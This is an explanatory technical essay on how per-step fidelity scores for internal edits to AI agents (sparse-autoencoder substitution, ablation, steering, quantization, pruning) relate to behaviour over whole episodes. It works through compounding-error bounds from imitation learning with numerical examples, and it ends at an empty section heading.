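# Why step-by-step fidelity does not predict how an internally edited AI agent behaves over a long task

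## What is an internal edit, and how is its fidelity measured?

An AI agent is a trained model that works on a task by acting, observing the result and acting again. Examples include a robot controller that moves an arm and a coding assistant that runs a program and reads the error message. An internal edit is a change to the inside of such a model. Researchers often make these edits to learn how the model works or to make it cheaper to run. The unmodified model is the reference agent, and the model with the edit is the edited agent.

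Researchers usually check an edit one step at a time. They take situations logged while the reference agent was acting, feed each one to both the reference agent and the edited agent, and compare the internal values or the next action. An edit can do very well on this check and still make the agent fail its tasks. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the robot policy OpenVLA ran on reconstructions of its own internal values. One set of reconstructions kept 99.9% of the variance, but success in simulation fell from 68% to zero. Conversely, an edit may change many single actions without changing how tasks end.

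### The agent loop

At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t. The agent receives an observation of that state, such as a camera image or the output of a shell command, runs its internal computation and emits an action a_t. The action changes the environment, and the agent observes the result at the next step. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it.

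For a language-model agent, the state has to include the whole transcript so far, so the agent's own earlier words are part of its next input. Within this loop, each command or message involves a smaller one, because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the ones it has just produced.

The internal computation runs through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long vector of numbers, called activations, to the next. In OpenVLA, each vector has 4,096 entries.

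The best-known figures on the length of task that current agents can complete come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The length of task that frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to reporting by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). These lengths measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, according to METR's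 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Still, these tasks are long in the sense that matters for an edit, because later steps depend on earlier ones. METR's typical multi-hour task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only in light of what the agent has already tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task.

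### The kinds of edit

Some edits act on activations while the model runs. The most common in interpretability research uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation h as a short list of active features z and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues used 32,768 possible features, of which about 64 were active at a time. *SAE substitution* discards h and passes the reconstruction ĥ to the next layer. A *transcoder* is a sparse network that learns to produce a component's output from that component's input, so a researcher can use it to replace the component itself, such as one of the model's feed-forward blocks.

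*Ablation* sets a feature or a whole activation to zero, or to its average. One might ablate a feature that is active whenever a robot's gripper closes, to see whether the gripper still closes. *Scaling* multiplies chosen features by a factor α instead. Jin and colleagues scale a set S of features by adding only the resulting difference to the original activation:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1) \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

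Here d_i is the direction that feature i contributes to the reconstruction. Setting α = 0 ablates the features, α = 1 changes nothing, and α = 2 doubles their contribution. The edit keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture, so it is much less disruptive than substitution.

Scaling has no effect on an inactive feature (z_i = 0), however large α is. *Steering*, by contrast, adds a direction whether or not the feature is active. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) steered a model of patients' disease histories by adding up to twice a feature's typical strong activation, or subtracting as much. Subtracting a fixed amount can push the feature well below zero, whereas ablating it sets it to exactly zero.

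Other edits change the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *Weight editing* alters a few of them to change one behaviour, for instance to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Quantization* stores weights with fewer bits, rounding each one to the nearest available value. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so 0.73 might become 0.75. *Pruning* sets some weights, often the smallest, to zero. *Low-rank truncation* replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and a rank-256 version of it needs 2.1 million, an eighth as many.

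The right meaning of "fidelity" depends on the edit's purpose. Quantization, pruning and truncation save memory or time, and substitution tests whether a readable set of features captures what the model does. With these edits, the ideal edited agent behaves exactly like the reference agent. Ablation, steering and weight editing are meant to change something, either to test what a feature causes or to correct the model, so fidelity matters for everything the researcher did not intend to change.

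### Scores for a single step

The standard score for activations is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always predicting the mean activation h̄. Some papers report the fraction itself as a normalized error, as *ProtSAE* (2025) does for protein models. FVE depends on which log of activations it is computed on. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), features for OpenVLA left 19.5% of the variance unexplained on the frames used to fit them and 22.3% at unseen initial states. For the action-producing part of another policy, π0.5, the unexplained share rose from 19.3% to 24.6% on held-out layouts. Some of the increase is probably due to overfitting.

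For language models the next score is usually loss recovered. It rests on cross-entropy (CE), the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

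The computation runs the model on the same text three times: once intact, once with the activation set to zero, and once with the activation replaced by its reconstruction. The text is ordinary existing prose. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, none of which the SAE was trained on.

An edit can easily get a high percentage on this score, because zeroing a layer damages the model so badly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the raw increases in loss for nine language models. In one of them, Pythia-6.9B, substitution raised cross-entropy from 2.97 to 3.20 nats (units of natural logarithm), which means that the geometric mean probability of the true next token fell by about 21%. If zeroing the layer reduced the model to uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens, a loss of 10.8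 nats, this edit would score 97%. If the baseline instead replaced the activation with its mean, and the loss rose only to 6 nats, the same edit would score 92%. Both baselines are in use, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that scores with different baselines are not comparable. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) puts its own score of 98.2% in a footnote and proposes a more natural measure, the amount of pretraining compute needed to produce a model with the same loss as the edited one.

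The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' predictions directly. If p is the reference model's distribution over next tokens and q the edited model's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two models' distributions are the same, but cross-entropy can be equal even when they differ. For example, if two tokens are each correct half the time, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the edited model gives 0.4 and 0.6, both models have the same cross-entropy, so loss recovered is 100%. The KL divergence is still 0.08 nats, and the edited model always ranks the other token first.

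Action agreement is the score that would catch the flip. Over N logged states it is the share in which both agents prefer the same action:

$$A = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s_i) = \arg\max_a \hat{\pi}(a \mid s_i)\right]$$

with π̂ for the edited policy. Where actions are continuous, such as joint movements, a distance between the two action vectors does the same job. Antal and colleagues report several of these scores side by side: their reconstructions explain over 99.7% of the variance and preserve the top prediction at over 98% of positions. Their model predicts entries in health records and never acts on its predictions, so for its ordinary use a per-step check is close to the whole story.

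### Three rungs

FVE measures *activation fidelity*, how closely the edited internal values match the originals. KL divergence and action agreement measure *action fidelity*, how closely the next action or next-token distribution matches in the same situation. Loss recovered is a rougher proxy for action fidelity. Activation fidelity and action fidelity together make up per-step fidelity. *Episode fidelity* is how closely the edited agent matches the reference agent in outcomes and conduct over complete tasks. One measure of it is the success rate over whole episodes while reconstructions replace the original activations, which Jin and colleagues call the hooked success rate.

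A good score on one measure of fidelity does not guarantee a good score on the next. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. Part a encodes the position of a robot's arm and has variance 99. Part b is +1 when the gripper should close and −1 when it should open, equally often, so its variance is 1. The next layer closes the gripper when b is above zero. A reconstruction that copies a exactly and replaces b with its average, 0, explains 99% of the variance. But the gripper never closes, so the edited agent agrees with the reference agent only half the time. A reconstruction that keeps b and replaces a with its average explains 1% of the variance but gets every gripper decision right.

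When the decision is rarer, an edited agent can score well on action agreement and still fail the task. Suppose the reference agent closes the gripper at just one step in an episode of 100, with b = 10 at that step and 0 at all the others, and the next layer closes the gripper when b is above 5. The variance of b is still about 1, so a reconstruction without b still explains 99% of the total variance. Action agreement on the logged steps is now also 99%, because the edited agent differs only at the step where the gripper should close, but it never picks anything up.

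In real models too, the directions that hold the most variance are not always the ones that most affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split the activation vectors for concepts into a part built from directions that strongly affect the output and a remainder. The first part held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept brought that concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5%. The models were proprietary and Shi and colleagues know of no replication, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The survey also describes the reverse case. Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the highest variance at one site had no functional effect after the first position in the text, yet an ordinary SAE used 593 features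 to represent it.

Activation fidelity is still informative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that when sparsity is fixed and only the autoencoder's size varies, squared error follows a clean power law with both KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy. So within one family of SAEs, better reconstruction tends to mean better next-token predictions. The link is looser between families. The SAE built in *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had the lowest squared error in nearly all settings on biomedical questions, but its loss recovered was only comparable to that of a plain TopK SAE, slightly lower at four or fewer active features and higher at eight or more.

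### Recorded and visited states

All the per-step scores above are averages over a set of states, normally recorded states, which were logged while the reference agent acted. The states the edited agent reaches by itself are called visited states. In the gripper example, every recorded state after the grasp has an object in the robot's hand, but the edited agent goes through the same part of the episode with an empty hand. The log contains no such state, so 99% agreement on the log is no evidence about what the agent will do with an empty hand. This kind of mismatch between the states in a test and the states in use is called covariate shift.

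In language models, the same gap exists between teacher forcing and free generation. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct or recorded text before it, even if the model would have written something different. Loss recovered is by definition a teacher-forced score. Suppose the recorded sentence puts a meeting on Tuesday and the edited model would have put it on Thursday. The teacher-forced test counts one error, and the model continues from "Tuesday". In a closed-loop run (also called a rollout), the model continues from "Thursday" and may go on to book the wrong room.

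Researchers can, however, compute action agreement on visited states by running the edited agent and computing, at each state it reaches, the action the reference agent would have taken. Episode fidelity can be measured only with complete closed-loop runs, and it takes many of them because even an unedited agent varies from run to run. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This variation is the noise floor, and an edit's effect must exceed it to be detectable.

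Researchers probably rely on logs largely because running agents on full tasks takes so long. METR makes six runs per task, around a thousand in all, and typically needs at least a week or two to evaluate one model. By contrast, running all eight metrics of the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) on an SAE with 16,000 features takes about 110 minutes on a single graphics card, according to figures collected by Shi and colleagues.

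## How much damage can a small error at each step do over a whole episode?

Scoring an agent on a log takes much less work than running it through whole episodes, so it would be useful to know what the score implies about those episodes. Most of the answer comes from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator's errors compound and the possible damage grows with the square of the number of steps.

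### The edited agent as an imitator

Treat the reference agent as the expert and the edited agent as its imitator. The reference agent's log takes the place of the expert's demonstrations. The imitator's error rate is the share of recorded states in which the two agents choose different actions:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr_{s_t \sim \pi}\left[\hat{\pi}(s_t) \neq \pi(s_t)\right]$$

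Here π is the reference policy, π̂ is the edited policy, and the subscript means the states come from episodes in which the reference agent acted. So ε is one minus the action agreement A, computed over complete recorded episodes.

The analogy is exact for the bounds in this section, because the proofs compare two policies in the same environment regardless of whether the second came from training, rounding the weights or deleting a feature. The expert doesn't have to be good at the task either. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that their expert can be any policy.

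The analogy fails for results about learning. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations an imitator needs does not grow with the horizon. Their imitator has to be trained on the demonstrations with a logarithmic loss, and the main results assume that the expert is among the policies it could learn. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover pruning, which involves no imitation, or an SAE with 64 active features, which usually can't reproduce the reference agent exactly.

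With ablation and steering, some of the disagreements are intended. The bounds still hold, but they limit how much outcomes can change, for better or worse.

### Why success falls by at most Tε

Suppose that both agents are deterministic, so that each always picks the same action in a given state. A language model behaves this way if it always takes its most probable token. Run the two agents side by side on the same task, with the same random events in the environment. As long as they choose the same actions, they see the same states. The edited agent therefore stays on the reference agent's path until the first state on that path where the two disagree, and the chance that it ever leaves is

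$$\Pr[\text{leaves the path}] = \Pr\left[\hat{\pi}(s_t) \neq \pi(s_t) \text{ for some } t\right] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr\left[\hat{\pi}(s_t) \neq \pi(s_t)\right] = T\varepsilon$$

The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). Equivalently, Tε is the average number of disagreements per recorded episode, and the share of episodes with at least one disagreement can't exceed that average. The formula involves only states on the reference agent's path, so a log is enough to estimate it.

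If the edited agent never leaves the path, the episode ends as it would have for the reference agent. The two agents' success rates therefore differ by at most Tε. With ε = 1% and T = 50, success can fall by at most 50 percentage points.

With ε = 1% and T = 100, the bound allows total failure, as happened in the gripper example of the previous section. The agents disagreed at one step in 100, so Tε = 1, and the edited agent never completed the task.

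Many agents sample their actions at random, and for them agreement on the most probable action is not enough. Suppose the reference agent gives two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the edited agent gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Both prefer the first action, so action agreement is perfect, but they behave very differently. The right replacement for the disagreement rate is the total variation distance:

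$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\right|$$

In this example, TV is 0.48. TV is the chance that the two agents act differently when their random draws are coordinated to make them agree as often as possible, so the side-by-side argument still holds with TV in place of disagreement. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding bound for costs that add up over an episode. For continuous actions, such as joint movements, two agents almost never match exactly, so a useful bound has to account for how far apart their actions are.

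For a language-model agent, "the same path" is a strict condition because the state includes the transcript. An edited agent that issues the right command but words its reasoning differently has already left the path. Most such departures are probably harmless, but in this argument they all count as possible failures, just as serious ones do.

### Costs that add up

Success is a single yes or no at the end of an episode. Other outcomes accumulate, such as the time a car spends off the road or the number of parcels a robot drops. Let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of an episode. Ross and Bagnell's bound, in the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

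$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The proof adds one step to the previous result. At most a share Tε of episodes contain a disagreement, and a disagreement can add at most T to its episode's loss, so the average added loss is at most T × Tε. Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* proves a version for rewards in the same way. It also covers an expert that acts at random and an imitator that always makes one fixed choice. The guarantee is then weaker, with 2√ε in place of ε, so an error rate of 1% counts as 20%.

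Foster and colleagues give one formula that covers both success and reward accumulated step by step. If the total reward of an episode of T steps ranges from 0 to R, and the error at each step is ε, the loss is at most of order R × T × ε. When the only reward is 1 for success, R = 1 and the bound is Tε. When every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R = T and the bound is T²ε.

The timing of the errors matters too. If the first disagreement comes at step t, it can spoil only the T − t + 1 steps that are left. When the disagreement rate is ε at every step, the extra cost is therefore at most

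$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

which is about half of T²ε. The full T²ε is possible only if the disagreements come at the very start.

### An agent that never recovers

Suppose an edited robot has to follow a painted line for 50 steps, and at each step on the line it has a 1% chance of steering off. Once it is off, its camera shows only bare floor, and it never finds the line again. The reference agent never leaves the line, so the log contains only states on the line, where the edited robot disagrees with the reference agent just 1% of the time.

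The robot has lost step t if it made an error at any of steps 1 to t, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over the episode gives the expected number of lost steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the expected loss is 10.9 steps. About 40% of episodes contain an error, and those episodes lose an average of 28 steps each. If the robot got back to the line after one step, it would lose only one step per error, and the expected loss would be Tε = 0.5 steps. The score on the log would be 99% in both cases.

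| Steps in the episode | Lost steps, recovery after one step | Lost steps, no recovery | Limit from T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 500 | 5 | 402 | 500 (all steps) |

All rows use an error rate of 1%. Without recovery, going from 10 to 50 steps multiplies the loss by about 20, close to the 25 that quadratic growth would give. Over longer episodes the growth slows, because the robot can't lose more steps than the episode has.

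Several known cases match the quadratic rate. In one, constructed by Ross and Bagnell, the edited agent's cost is exactly (1 − εT)J(π) + T²ε. This happens when all the error falls on the first step. With probability εT, the agent makes the wrong choice there and incurs the full cost at every step. Otherwise, it does as well as the reference agent.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, study tasks with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. They find the same quadratic growth with the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that still matter. In their worst case, too, the first move settles the outcome, because the agent goes from the starting state to one of two others and stays there.

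An older example, which Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen, concerns labelling a sequence. The program predicts each yes-or-no label from its own previous prediction, and it is wrong with probability ε when the previous label is correct. One mistake can then flip every label after it, until a second mistake happens to flip them back. A reply to the blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?* gives the expected number of wrong labels:

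$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{(1-2\varepsilon) - (1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}$$

For small T, this is about T²ε/2. With ε = 1% and T = 50, it is 9.4 wrong labels. In a very long sequence, the mistakes cancel so often that about half the labels are right, which is no better than guessing.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues point out that an ordinary imitator would learn to act perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's problem from a single demonstration, so the quadratic rate there could reflect a poor choice of imitator. They therefore prove that for any method of learning from a limited number of demonstrations, there is some task on which the loss grows with T². This is true even if the learner can question the expert during its own runs, as in the training method DAgger. Ross and Bagnell's simpler example is enough for an internal edit, because the researcher already has an edited agent with some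 error rate and wants to know how much loss that rate could lead to.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains that avoiding quadratic growth requires recovery from past mistakes. Some evidence suggests that language-model agents often fail to recover. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but the response did not remove the error in any of them. The sample leaves out runs that succeeded after an agent corrected a mistake, so it can't show how often agents recover overall.

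Judging by the same runs, errors tend to come early. The median fault entered 18% of the way through, but if faults were equally likely at every step, the median should be a little under halfway. These agents were unedited, and an edit might introduce errors at different points. But if an edit's errors also cluster near the start, the damage without recovery will be closer to T²ε than to half of it.

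### Multiplying the success rates

A more familiar calculation raises the success rate of one step to the power of the number of steps. With ε = 1% and T = 50,

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T = 0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

so about 60% of episodes should be free of errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the formula around to find the horizon at which an agent reaches a given success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(1 − ε). At 99% accuracy per step, success drops to one half after 69 steps.

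This formula needs much stronger assumptions than the union bound. Every step must have the same error rate, errors at different steps must be independent, and a single error must ruin the episode. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* states these conditions, including the absence of self-correction.

The formula's figure of 60% depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If all of the edited agent's disagreements fall in 1% of the recorded episodes, where it gets every step wrong, then 99% of episodes are free of errors. If the disagreements are spread as thinly as possible, with never more than one per episode, only 50% of episodes are free of errors. The 60% is near the bottom of this range. Both agents have an error rate of 1%, so they get the same average score on the log.

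Errors in practice probably cluster. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) measured step errors in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and found that they were positively linked within a game for both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates underestimated how often an agent would get that far without an error. The correct calculation multiplies conditional rates instead:

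$$\Pr[\text{no error in } T \text{ steps}] = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

where λ_t, the hazard, is the chance of an error at step t given that there has been none before it.

The hazard, meaning the chance that an episode still free of errors goes wrong at the next step, can fall over time even if no single episode gets easier. This happens because the episodes still free of errors are increasingly those on which the edit does no damage. For example, if an edit does no damage on half of the tasks and causes a 2% error rate per step on the other half, the average starts at 1%. After 50 steps, 68% of episodes are free of errors, compared with 60% if every task had a 1% error rate. After 200 steps, the figures are 51% and 13%.

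Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard rate for AI agents in general falls during a task, and gives up an earlier hypothesis that it was constant. Agents therefore do better on long tasks than you would predict by multiplying a constant per-step success rate. This doesn't improve the guarantee, because only the union bound holds for every pattern of errors, including the worst.

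### The bound from KL divergence

Researchers who edit language models tend to report KL divergence rather than disagreement, and it leads to a similar bound. Write P for the probability of a whole episode under the reference agent and P̂ for its probability under the edited agent. Each is a product of terms for the agent's actions and terms for the environment's responses. Both agents face the same environment, so its terms cancel in the ratio P/P̂. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

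$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \hat{P}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \hat{\pi}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right] = T\kappa$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, a textbook result that *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) cites from Cover and Thomas. Here κ is the mean divergence per step on recorded states. The formula is exact and involves no states the edited agent reaches by itself. *FAIR-Calib* (2026) uses the same decomposition to quantize diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds. It adds up the divergence from each round, measured on the states the original model visits.

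Pinsker's inequality then gives the effect on outcomes. For any event, the probabilities under the two agents differ by at most the square root of half the divergence, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out. If the event is that the task succeeds,

$$\left|\Pr_{\pi}[\text{success}] - \Pr_{\hat{\pi}}[\text{success}]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{T\kappa}{2}}$$

Suppose an edit has a mean KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token, and each of the agent's steps is 300 tokens long. One step then contributes 0.3 nats, for which Pinsker's inequality allows the success rate to change by up to 39 percentage points. After seven steps the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the change. The bound from the related Bretagnolle–Huber inequality always stays below 1, but at 2 nats (just under seven steps) it still allows a change of up to 93 points.

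To limit the change to 5 points over 50 such steps, or 15,000 tokens, κ would have to be about 0.0000003 nats per token, 3,000 times smaller than in the example. The substitution in Pythia-6.9B described in the previous section raised the cross-entropy by 0.23 nats per token. With a KL divergence of that size, Pinsker's inequality would no longer place any limit on the change after nine tokens.

The bound on total error depends on whether one applies Pinsker's inequality before or after summing over tokens. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) applies it to single tokens, which bounds the average total variation distance per token by √(κ/2). For κ = 0.001 this is about 0.022, so the sum over tokens reaches 1, where it guarantees nothing, after only 45 tokens. Summing the divergences first and applying the inequality once at the end gives a bound that does not reach 1 until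 2,000 tokens. The paper's warning that mean token KL does not control long rollouts or downstream accuracy is slightly too strong. By the chain rule, a small enough mean KL does control both, but it would have to be far below the values that people usually report.

The chain rule also requires averaging the KL divergence over episodes that the reference agent itself produced. Researchers often compute it on web pages or other existing prose instead, but even a very small value there implies nothing about the divergence on an agent's episodes.

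These bounds describe the worst case, and real models often do much better. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, maths, code and retrieval. All six kept their original accuracy as long as the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. At 0.01, Pinsker's inequality gives no guarantee beyond 200 tokens, and a worked solution to a maths problem can easily be longer. Most small changes in wording evidently didn't affect the answer. These tests are weak evidence about an agent that takes 50 actions in a row, because the model answers a question and stops, with no environment to react to its mistakes.

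### How small the error rate has to be

Per-step action fidelity limits what can happen over an episode, but the limit is useful only when the error rate is of order 1/T. To be sure that success falls by no more than δ, a researcher needs ε ≤ δ/T. If the agent's tasks take 100 steps and the largest acceptable fall is 5 percentage points, ε must be at most 0.0005, or one disagreement in 2,000 steps. An edit can look excellent on a log and still fall far short of this standard. An edited agent with 98% action agreement would disagree with the reference agent an average of twice per 100-step episode, and the bound would not rule out failure in every episode.

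Error rates this low are possible, at least on some tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake. The system chose each move by a vote among several samples, which corrected most errors before they took effect. The researchers estimated the success rate per step beforehand on a random subset of the steps. That estimate is easy to make for Towers of Hanoi because the correct move is always known. For most agents, the closest substitute for a known correct move is the reference agent's own choice.

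Measuring such a low rate takes thousands of steps. If the true error rate were 0.0005, the chance of finding no disagreement in n independently sampled steps would be 0.9995^n, which falls below 5% at about n = 6,000. So about 6,000 steps with no disagreement are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is below 0.0005. If one step disagrees, the required number of steps rises to about 9,500.

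Steps from the same episode usually aren't independent, so they can't each be counted as a separate sample. Foster and colleagues note that a longer trajectory doesn't reliably provide more information, because the samples within it depend on one another. In the worst case, 60 episodes of 100 steps provide only as much information as 60 independent samples, not 6,000.

Counting episodes instead of steps avoids this problem. The edited agent leaves the path only in episodes with at least one disagreement, so the success rate can fall by at most the share of such episodes. If 59 independent recorded episodes contain no disagreement, that share is below 5% with 95% confidence. This test takes 5,900 steps, almost the same computation as before, and assumes nothing about how errors are distributed within an episode. Counting episodes also gives a tighter bound when errors cluster, because an episode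 with ten disagreements counts only once.

Activation fidelity gives no comparable bound, even when the score is nearly perfect. In the earlier robot-arm example, the reconstruction that lost the gripper signal explained 99% of the variance. If the arm's position had a variance of 9,999 instead of 99, the same reconstruction would explain 99.99% and still get half of the gripper decisions wrong. A bound on action errors would also require knowing how strongly the later layers amplify an activation error and how close the reference agent is to choosing a different action, and the fraction of variance explained does not measure either.

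## When do small errors die out, and when do they grow?

The T²ε limit describes an agent that goes wrong early and never gets back on course. Even a small chance of getting back changes the result. The line-following robot in the previous section has a 1% chance of steering off the line at each step. If it also has a 10% chance per step of finding the line again, it loses 3.8 steps on average over 50 steps instead of 10.9, and 45 over 500 steps instead of 402. In the long run the robot spends about 9% of its time off the line, so the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

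### Recoverability

*Recoverability* is how much one wrong action costs if the reference agent takes over immediately afterwards. Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected cost of the rest of the episode when the agent takes action a in state s at step t and the reference agent chooses every later action. The largest possible cost of a single wrong action is then

$$u = \max_{s,\,a,\,t}\left[Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

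Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, restate a bound by Ross and colleagues that uses this quantity:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi) + u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

Here ε′ is the disagreement rate on visited states instead of recorded ones. To see why the bound holds, suppose the edited agent acts for the first few steps and the reference agent then takes over. Moving the handover one step later gives the edited agent one more action, which adds at most u to the cost, and only if the two agents disagree at that step. Moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end takes T such moves, so the total added cost is at most u times the expected number of disagreements.

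If only success matters, u is the largest drop in the chance of success that one wrong action can cause. Suppose the worst an agent can do is mistype a command, which lowers its chance of success by 2 percentage points because it has less time left. With ε′ = 1% and T = 50, success then falls by at most 1 point. But u is a maximum over all states, so if the agent could delete the only copy of a file somewhere in the task, u might be close to 1, even if the edited agent never does this. Averaging the drop in the chance of success over the disagreements that actually occur gives a much better estimate.

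ε′ can't be measured from a log. Suppose the reference agent could steer the robot back to the line in one step from anywhere on the bare floor. Then u is 1 lost step. The edited robot that never finds the line disagrees with the reference agent on 1% of recorded states, but it disagrees at every step on the floor, which raises the rate to 22% on the states it visits. The bound is therefore 50 × 22%, or about 11 lost steps, which is what the robot loses. For small errors to die out, the task must allow recovery and the edited agent must also take the right actions after a mistake.

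### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by how well the imitator can match the expert and by how much the expert's log covers the situations the imitator encounters.

In the *easy* regime, the imitator can represent the expert exactly, so with enough data its error rate goes to zero and there are no errors to compound. An edited agent is in this position only if the edit never changes an action, as with very mild rounding of the weights.

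In the *hard* regime, some error is unavoidable and the imitator can reach states that the expert never visits. The log contains no example of how to recover from them, so the loss can grow with T² unless the imitator can ask the expert what to do in those states. Human experts are often unavailable for this, but a researcher can always query the reference agent.

Between these is the *Goldilocks* regime, where some error is unavoidable but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the imitator visits a state and how often the expert does. The error rate on visited states is then at most Cε, and the extra cost is at most

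$$\min\left(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon\right)$$

With T = 50, ε = 1%, u = 1 and C = 4, the result is 2 lost steps, compared with 25 from T²ε. Spencer and colleagues think many real problems are of this kind.

For a language-model agent, C is rarely useful because the state includes the whole transcript. If the edited model gives each token of a 10,000-token transcript a probability 1% higher than the reference model does, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole transcript is 1.01^10,000, or about 10^43. A researcher would have to compare something coarser, such as the contents of the files the agent is working on.

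Spencer and colleagues also describe how an agent's own actions can cause further errors. A human driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a car trained on human driving can learn to predict its next action from its last one. This works well on recorded data, but on the road, a car that brakes once by mistake will then predict more braking and stay stopped. They found that the standard benchmarks for imitation learning missed such problems, because the benchmarks were in the easy regime and plain imitation did very well on them.

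### Guarantees that do not depend on the horizon

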